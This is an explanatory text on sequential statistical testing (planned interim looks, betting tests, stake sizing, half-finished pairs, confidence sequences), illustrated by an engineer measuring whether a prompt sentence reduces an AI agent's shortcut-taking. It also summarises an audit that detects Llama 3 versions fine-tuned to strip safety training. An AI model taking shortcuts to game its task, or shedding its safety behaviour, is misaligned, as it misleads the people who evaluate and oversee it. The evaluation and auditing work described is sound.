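| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Testing after every ten pairs, up to 80, would give about an 18% chance of a false positive. An engineer who kept collecting pairs and testing forever would eventually get a significant result even if the sentence had no effect.

Stopping early because the result looks hopeless cannot create a false positive, since the engineer then reports no effect, but it does lower the power.

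### A few planned looks

Medical statisticians had this problem long before AI evaluators did. Their usual solution is to plan a small number of interim analyses and set a stricter threshold at each one, so that the false-positive rates add up to 5%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) traces this approach to work from the 1970s and 1980s.

An early look barely raises the false-positive rate if its threshold is strict enough. In the earlier example with 20 equal-sized differences, the final test rejects if at least 15 have the same sign. If the engineer also looks after ten pairs and stops only if all ten agree, the overall false-positive rate rises from 4.1% to 4.2%, so the final threshold can stay at 15. Stopping when at least nine of the ten agree would raise the rate to 5.4%, and the final threshold would have to rise to 16.

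With differences of unequal size, the software has to find the thresholds by flipping signs. Plamadeala and Rosenberger (2012), in *Sequential monitoring with conditional randomization tests*, worked out how to do this for clinical trials. Here is their method, adapted to matched pairs with looks after 27, 54 and 81 pairs:

1. Before the experiment, decide how much of the 5% each look may use. One standard formula lets the looks up to a fraction *t* of the planned pairs use 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√*t*), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This allots 0.07% to the first look, 1.57% to the second and 3.36% to the third.
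2. At the first look, flip the signs of the 27 differences at random many times. Find the size of sum that only 0.07% of the patterns exceed, and stop if the actual sum exceeds it.
3. At the second look, flip the signs of all 54 differences. Set aside the patterns that would already have stopped the experiment at the first look. Choose the threshold so that the remaining patterns beyond it make up 1.57% of the total.
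4. At the third look, do the same with all 81 differences and the last 3.36%.

Under the sharp null, the actual signs are a random draw from all possible patterns, so the chance of stopping at any of the three looks is at most 5%, apart from error in estimating the thresholds. The first look needs at least 100,000 random patterns, because only about seven in 10,000 lie beyond its threshold. In a simulated example with 350 patients and three looks, Plamadeala and Rosenberger got a false-positive rate of 4.95% for a test at the 5% level.

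The engineer can move a look for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a holiday, but promising scores in the latest results are not a valid reason to bring it forward.

### Betting on each pair

Another kind of test lets the engineer check the results after every pair and stop at any time. The engineer starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, for each pair, bets half the current capital that the treated episode will have the lower shortcut score. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The engineer rejects the sharp null if the capital ever reaches 20.

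| Pair | Capital if every pair favours the sentence | Capital if only the third pair does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 2.53 |
| 6 | 11.39 | 3.80 |
| 7 | 17.09 | 5.70 |
| 8 | 25.63 | 8.54 |

Eight straight successes are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.63. With one failure, the engineer needs ten successes, so the test in the last column could not reject before the eleventh pair.

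The false-positive rate is at most 5% whenever the engineer stops. The proof needs only the fair coin:

1. Under the sharp null, the two scores in a pair are fixed and the coin decides which of them belongs to the treated episode. If the scores differ, the bet is equally likely to win or lose, whatever happened in earlier pairs. The expected multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the expected capital stays at 1.
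2. Suppose the engineer stops betting when the capital reaches 20, or after *n* pairs if it never does. Each bet is fair, so skipping the later ones does not change the expected final capital, which is still 1.
3. Let *q* be the chance that the capital reaches 20 within *n* pairs. The capital is never negative, so its expected final value is at least 20*q*. Therefore 20*q* ≤ 1, and *q* is at most 5%. This is true for every *n*, however large.

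The general result dates from 1939 and is named after the mathematician Jean Ville. *Interactive rank testing by betting* (Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman, 2020) applied it to randomized experiments, including paired ones and ones where subjects keep arriving. If the capital has not reached 20 when the planned pairs run out, the engineer can collect more pairs and keep betting without any correction.

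A one-sided sign-flip test with five planned pairs can reject at the 5% level after five successes, because 1/2⁵ is 0.031. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains that an ordinary test is an all-or-nothing bet. Staking everything on each of five pairs turns a capital of 1 into 32 if all five succeed, but one failure reduces it to zero for good. Staking half each time requires three more successes to reject, but leaves some capital to continue with after a failure.

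A capital of 20 is also stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.05. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (Vovk, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that equates a p-value of 0.05 with a capital of about 3.2, and a p-value of 0.01 with a capital of 10. The higher threshold is needed to be able to stop at any time.

The eight-pair rule tests only for a reduction in shortcuts. To test for effects in both directions, the engineer can split the capital equally between the two directions, bet with each half separately and reject the null hypothesis when the halves add up to at least 20. This takes ten straight successes instead of eight.

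### How much to stake

The 1.5 and 0.5 come from staking half the capital on every pair. If the engineer stakes a share *s* and a share *q* of the pairs favour the sentence, the logarithm of the capital grows per pair by an average of

*q* ln(1 + *s*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*).

The capital grows fastest in the long run when the fraction staked, *s*, equals 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of pairs that favour the sentence. Staking half is therefore best when 75% of the pairs favour it. With that stake, the capital shrinks in the long run if fewer than 63% do, even if the sentence works.

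Suppose the sentence in the planned experiment lowers scores by one point and the pair differences have a standard deviation of about 3. The score will then be lower with the sentence in roughly 63% of the pairs, and a bettor who stakes half the capital on each pair will make almost no progress. With a stake of a quarter, the capital takes about 90 pairs on average to reach 20. Under the same assumptions, the ordinary test needs 71 pairs for 80% power, partly because it uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs.

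The bets can also depend on the sizes of the pair differences. Duan and colleagues point out that, under the null, the sign of a pair difference is still a fair coin toss after the analyst has seen its size and the covariates. The software could therefore stake more on pairs with large differences, or use earlier pairs to decide how much to stake.

Zampieri (2025), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, measured how much power betting tests lose in simulated medical trials without pairs. Each trial had 712 patients, enough to give an ordinary test 80% power to detect a fall in deaths from 40% to 30%. A betting test that learned its stakes from the data detected the effect in about half of the trials, typically a little past the trial's halfway point. Power was 71% when the stakes were chosen in advance for the correct effect size, and 42% when they were chosen for an effect half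 as large.

A planned test with two or three looks is therefore better when the engineer knows roughly how many tasks there will be. A betting test suits an experiment with no fixed end, such as one that runs until the next version of the agent is ready.

Betting on signs can also build up capital when the average effect is zero, and more pairs make this problem worse. In the earlier example, a sentence lowers nine scores in ten by one point and raises the tenth by nine, so the average effect is zero. If the pair differences follow this pattern, 90% of the bets win and the capital usually reaches 20 after about ten pairs.

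### Pairs that are only half finished

When software matches tasks on arrival, a pair can stay incomplete for days, so the first task may have a score before its partner exists. The proof still works if the pairs would be the same however the coins landed, but the engineer has to follow three rules.

The engineer can settle a bet only when both episodes have scores, and should settle the bets in an order fixed in advance, such as the order in which the pairs formed. Suppose that in every pair one task scores 8 and the other 2, with or without the sentence, and that the sentence delays the high-scoring task by two days. Of 16 pairs that start on Monday, about eight will finish by Tuesday. In all of these, the sentence went to the task that scores 2, so each pair looks like a success. Eight successes give a capital of 25.6, although the sentence changed no score. Settling the pairs in order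 means waiting for the slow ones, so the failures are counted too. An episode that never finishes also needs a score, assigned by a rule written beforehand.

*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) studies the same problem in online experiments. In the paper's simulation, the treatment makes customers buy sooner but spend less per purchase, so it looks better at first and worse later. Lindon and Kallus solve this by tracking each condition's total over calendar time, with a separate margin of error for each condition.

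The engineer must also set the stake without using the pair's assignment. In sequential matching, the first toss decides the conditions for both tasks, so the engineer may know them long before the second task runs. If the first task had the sentence and scored 0, the pair cannot fail, because no score is lower than 0. An engineer who raised the stake on such pairs would be betting on a result that was already known. Zampieri notes that the people running a trial may know the assignments, as long as the rule that sets the stake does not use the current one. A constant stake meets this requirement.

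Finally, the engineer may not drop an unfinished pair because of what its first member did. Suppose again that the pairs have scores of 8 and 2, and that the high-scoring task is equally likely to come first or second. Dropping every pair whose first task had the sentence and scored 8 removes half of the failures. Two thirds of the remaining pairs are then successes, which raises the expected multiplier from 1 to 1.17. The engineer can still end the whole experiment while some pairs are unfinished, because the proof covers stopping at any time.

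### Betting tests for language models

Researchers already use betting to compare language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test meant to let a regulator check whether a model still behaves like the version it approved. The test sends the same prompts to both versions and scores the answers, for example on toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, sets each bet.

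The simulation used ten versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to remove its safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. That check had only 24 repetitions per model, so the proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than the simulation.

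This test has no coin toss to assign treatments, so its guarantee depends on the prompts being independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models can read price charts, combines the scores of related questions and places one bet per group. With 40 prompts from four templates, this method would allow only four bets. Winning all four, with half the capital staked each time, would multiply the capital by about 5.1.

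*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses betting to rank several models, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses it to let an auditor search for weaknesses without naming them in advance. Such methods save less testing when the difference is small. Comparing two closely matched models may take almost the whole benchmark, according to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026).

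### The size of the effect after an early stop

An experiment that stops when the evidence is strong tends to stop when chance has inflated the observed effect, so its estimate is usually too large. In Zampieri's simulations with a true reduction of 5 percentage points, the median estimate at stopping was 7.9 points when the stakes were learned from the data and 6.5 when they matched the true effect. The false-positive rate is unaffected, but the inflated estimate would mislead a company weighing the benefit of the sentence against its drawbacks.

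An ordinary 95% interval has a similar problem, because its guarantee covers only a single analysis, at a time chosen in advance. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) offers a replacement called a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each observation. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average effect up to that point. The method requires outcomes with known limits, such as scores from 0 to 10. For matched pairs, the engineer would treat the difference within each pair as one observation.

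*Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) describes a version that relies only on the random assignment, so it allows for outcomes that drift over time or depend on one another. This suits an agent whose model or reviewer may change during the experiment. Its intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, and very wide if the experiment stops after a few lucky pairs. If the company needs to know how much the sentence helps, the engineer should keep collecting pairs after the capital reaches 20, until the interval is narrow enough for the decision.
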